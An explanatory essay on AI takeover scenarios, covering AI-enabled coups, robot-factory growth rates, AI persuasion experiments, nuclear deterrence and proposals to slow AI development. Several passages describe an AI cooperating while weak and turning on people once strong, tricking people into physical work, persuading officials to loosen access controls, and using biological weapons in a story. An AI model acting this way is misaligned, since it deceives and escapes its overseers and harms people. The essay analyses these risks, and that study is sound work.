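Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of so much acceleration by November. That is a reason both to take the new evidence seriously and to doubt the models. The new forecast depends heavily on METR's estimate for one company. It also covers only the first part of the story, since nobody has yet built a zone run by AI.

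### Who gives permission?

Governments could invite the AI to go around ordinary institutions, as they do in the story. A president or legislature would consent, but planning offices, environmental regulators and town councils would lose their say in the decision. The Energy Department did something similar on a small scale when it let companies start test reactors without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

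A small group could also use AI to seize power. Coups normally need many people to cooperate, and some may refuse. The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this safeguard by replacing soldiers and officials with systems that obey one leader. They also worry that someone might secretly build such loyalty into AI that a government later buys, or that a few people might have sole access to AI that can plan a coup or hack an army's systems.

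*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) adds an economic reason. Governments have had to take some account of their citizens because they need taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers funded by oil can often ignore the public, and full automation could put every government in that position.

A superintelligence could also act against everyone's wishes. Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), describes an AI that cooperates while weak and turns on people once strong enough to win. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that such an AI would not need a body at first, because it could pay people to do physical work or trick them into it. They think people can predict that it would win but not exactly how, just as a beginner can predict losing to a chess champion but not the champion's moves.

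One way of bypassing institutions can lead to another. *AI 2027* has two endings. In the one where the companies keep racing, governments willingly create the zones, and the AI kills people only when it no longer needs them. In the other, researchers slow down and make the AI obedient, and a committee of company leaders and officials controls it. The committee releases the AI to the public and lets everyone benefit, though nothing outside the committee would have forced it to.

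### Decisive strategic advantage

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to prevail over all rivals and dictate outcomes. Bostrom, who popularized the term, argued that the faster AI goes from human level to superintelligence, the more likely one project is to gain such a lead.

Alexander compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons. A country that has them when its rival does not could win any war, so it has an incentive to act before the rival catches up, and the rival has an incentive to stop it first. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union while only the United States had nuclear weapons, but the government did not attack. It had few bombs at first, the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe, and a surprise attack would have killed huge numbers of people. Having the only nuclear weapons was not enough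 to let the United States dictate outcomes.

How much a lead is worth depends on what is growing. If two economies grow at the same rate, the leader's advantage in output is

*advantage = 2^(L/T)*

where *L* is the lead and *T* is the time the economies take to double. Binder points out that with a doubling time of one year, a two-year lead means four times the production. In the story, however, China is only about three months behind. With the same doubling time, a three-month lead gives the United States just 19 percent more output, which is useful but hardly decisive.

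The same three months could matter much more in research. If AI makes progress in algorithms 50 times as fast, three months would bring about 12 years of progress at the old speed, at least until researchers run out of improvements to find. A lead this short could be decisive, but only if the holder quickly turned better algorithms into power, for example by breaking into a rival's computers. If it first had to build an army of robots, the rival would have time to catch up.

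### How fast could robots multiply?

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to begin by directing human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Factories run entirely by robots could then copy themselves about once a year with existing physical technology. Much later, tiny machines might copy themselves in days or weeks, as some living things do.

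Binder reaches a similar figure for robot factories in a different way. Every five years the US government asks businesses what they buy and from whom. Its tables show, for example, how much electricity, ore and machinery it takes to make aluminium. Binder used the 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, to calculate how fast the whole system could grow if machines replaced every worker and all output went into copying the system. Binder calculated that it would double about every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months.

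Today's economy could not grow like this because extra factories would have no workers. Binder thinks total output would take several years to double for the first time after AGI arrives, because there are few robots to start with and the machine tools for making more are scarce. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many humanoid robots manufacturers could build without a superintelligence directing the work. The world made about 16,000 in 2025. Denain and Rivière think that if demand jumped at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

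A million robots a month is 12 million a year. That is four to eight times the output Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable, and it comes two years sooner in the story. The comparison is rough because not all the robots in the story are humanoid. Denain and Rivière also leave out robots that build other robots, which would speed up production after the first few waves.

Some of the delay comes from construction. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to its first trial cars in eight months, with strong support from the city. A new plant in the West usually takes more than two years, but a company can convert an existing American car factory in six to ten months. Waiving permits could therefore save a lot of time in the West, though even the fastest projects would take much of 2028.

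Parts would also run short. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, which are gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The entire current supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Reducers are easier to make than computer chips, and Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise output 10 to 30 times by 2030. The wartime record suggests that money alone cannot expand production quickly. Even with enormous government funding, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

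Energy also limits how fast growth can go. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out that a solar panel needs time to generate as much energy as it took to make. If that takes a year, and all the electricity goes into making more panels, the power supply needs about eight months to double. Doubling would take longer if the same electricity also ran mines and robots. Another reader replied that panels could in principle generate that much energy within a day or two, since duckweed can double that fast, and that fusion might work better than solar power. Both are possible, but they would require technology that hasn't been invented yet.

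The estimates of yearly doubling all assume that machines can do essentially every physical job. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, because everyone else could move to that task. This assumes people can retrain quickly, which would be harder if the remaining task were something like repairing high-voltage equipment.

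### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the idea that enough intelligence brings control. They think power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, matters more. People today can do far more than their prehistoric ancestors because they have better technology, even though their brains are much the same. AI could likewise make its users more powerful without having power of its own, as long as they limit what it may do. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend monitoring, audits, and giving each system only the access its task requires.

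They also doubt that anyone can measure intelligence on a single scale. AI Futures Project replies that size is hard to define too. A snake may be longer than a person but lighter, yet a jumbo jet is clearly bigger than both. This is a fair answer about measurement, but it does not explain how a very intelligent system gets permission to run a factory.

In the story, officials hand over power in small steps because the AI's advice is good and they fear China. Access controls would not prevent this, because the people in charge of them would choose to loosen them. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that society should make such choices harder, for example by law. The disagreement is then largely about how governments would behave under pressure, and their past behavior has varied. Mississippi let xAI run its turbines without a permit, while California took away Cruise's permits within weeks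 of an accident.

The AI Futures Project accepts that monitoring is useful while AI is close to human ability, but doubts that ordinary security would hold against a much more capable opponent. Similarly, a bank can filter fraudulent emails, but an intelligence agency also has to worry that one of its own officers may be a spy.

### How persuasive is AI?

Alexander argues that human ability is unlikely to be the limit on persuasion, contrary to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not beat trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The most charismatic politicians are rare, like the fastest sprinters, which suggests they are merely the best of a large population. If human charisma were close to a natural limit, many people would be bunched just below it.

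Experiments published in 2025 give some support to each side. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss politics with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. A model they optimised for persuasion moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Training a model to persuade and telling it to use plenty of facts helped much more than tailoring the message to each person. The most persuasive models also made more false claims.

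People changed their views much less when those views were already firm. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Hause Lin et al.) found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris before the 2024 election moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is more than political advertisements usually achieve, but few of these voters would have changed sides.

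Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues ran a closer test of the prediction in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. Participants earned money for correct answers in a quiz while either a person or an AI tried to influence them. The human persuaders also stood to earn money if they succeeded, but the AI was better at talking participants into wrong answers, which cost the participants money. The human persuaders were not trained, so the prediction may still be right, but it looks weaker after this result.

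Quiz takers in these experiments have a few minutes and nobody to ask, so the results may overstate how easily an AI could persuade a general to put it in charge of weapons. The general has colleagues, lawyers and rivals who will argue the other side, perhaps with AI of their own. But the results may also understate an AI's influence, because the models tested are now old and an adviser who has been right for six months has an advantage over a stranger in an experiment.

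Kokotajlo's group says the story would still make sense if the AI were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. Many officials in the story already want to believe the AI is safe, and the AI supplies them with arguments. Proving that superhuman persuasion is impossible would therefore reduce the danger less than one might expect.

### Would rivals allow it?

A country that expected to lose everything to a rival's superintelligence would have a strong reason to interfere. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would sabotage each other's most threatening AI projects, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. They think the threat of sabotage could deter countries from racing to build superintelligence. But a government can count missiles from space much more easily than it can judge a rival's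 algorithms, so it might act too late or attack a project that was no threat.

Nuclear weapons give a country that has fallen behind in AI another way to resist. As long as some of its weapons would survive a first strike, nobody can safely invade it. In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani consider whether an attacker could use AI to remove this protection by finding hidden submarines and mobile launchers, disabling the systems that transmit launch orders, or shooting down any remaining missiles. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI may help with all three but will probably not make an attacker confident enough to strike.

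Arithmetic explains much of their caution. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and AI gives an attacker a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has about a 60 percent chance of destroying all ten. At 99 percent, there is still about a one in ten chance that at least one survives, and a single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities. The attacker also could not rehearse the whole operation against a real enemy.

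But the chances might not be independent. A new sensor that could find submarines anywhere in the ocean would expose all of them at once. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensors and more accurate missiles were already making nuclear forces easier to destroy. Edward Geist replies in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI can also help the side hiding its forces, for example by creating convincing decoys.

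Those who expect superintelligence also object that today's analysts may be unable to judge which defences would work against future weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, and analysts in 1925 could not have judged which defences would work against the weapons of 2025. But the defender might have advanced AI too, so confidence is unwise in either direction. In the story, both countries develop better missile interceptors and missiles that are harder to intercept.

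Deterrence also covers only some threats. A government can credibly threaten nuclear war over an invasion, but hardly over a rival's latest robot factory. A country could fall too far behind to catch up without facing an attack that justified a nuclear response. An AI acting against everyone has no cities to threaten, although it would need people's power stations and data centres until it had its own.

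Rivals might instead agree to slow down. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a plan for this that the AI Futures Project proposed in July 2026. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, locate all existing chips, and put them in data centres that both could inspect. Few factories can make these chips, so controlling new ones would be much easier than stopping countries from building ordinary robots. Binder doubts a ban on automation would last, because any country that allowed automation would soon be far richer than the others.

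### What would happen to the other dangers

A superintelligence that went around slow institutions could remove some of the dangers those institutions now manage. Robot factories could make solar panels and batteries much faster than today's industry can, and AI could design vaccines for viruses that no company finds profitable to study. In the story, by late 2029 most diseases have cures and poverty has ended.

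The same factories could make the dangers worse. Binder expects the economy to grow more slowly without fossil fuels, doubling in closer to two years than one. A government in a race might therefore burn coal and gas for as long as it could, which would speed up climate change. AI that can design a vaccine may also be able to design a virus. In the story, the AI that cures most diseases uses biological weapons the following year.

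Fear of a bypass could also start a war before any superintelligence existed. A government that thought it was about to lose its nuclear deterrent might put its missiles on higher alert or let commanders launch them after less time checking a warning. It could do this even if Winter-Levy and Lalwani were right and its submarines were perfectly safe.

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry most about decisions that people would have to make too quickly. They imagine the events of the past century happening ten times as fast, while people think at their usual speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis would then have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, the Americans would probably have chosen a very different and much riskier course.
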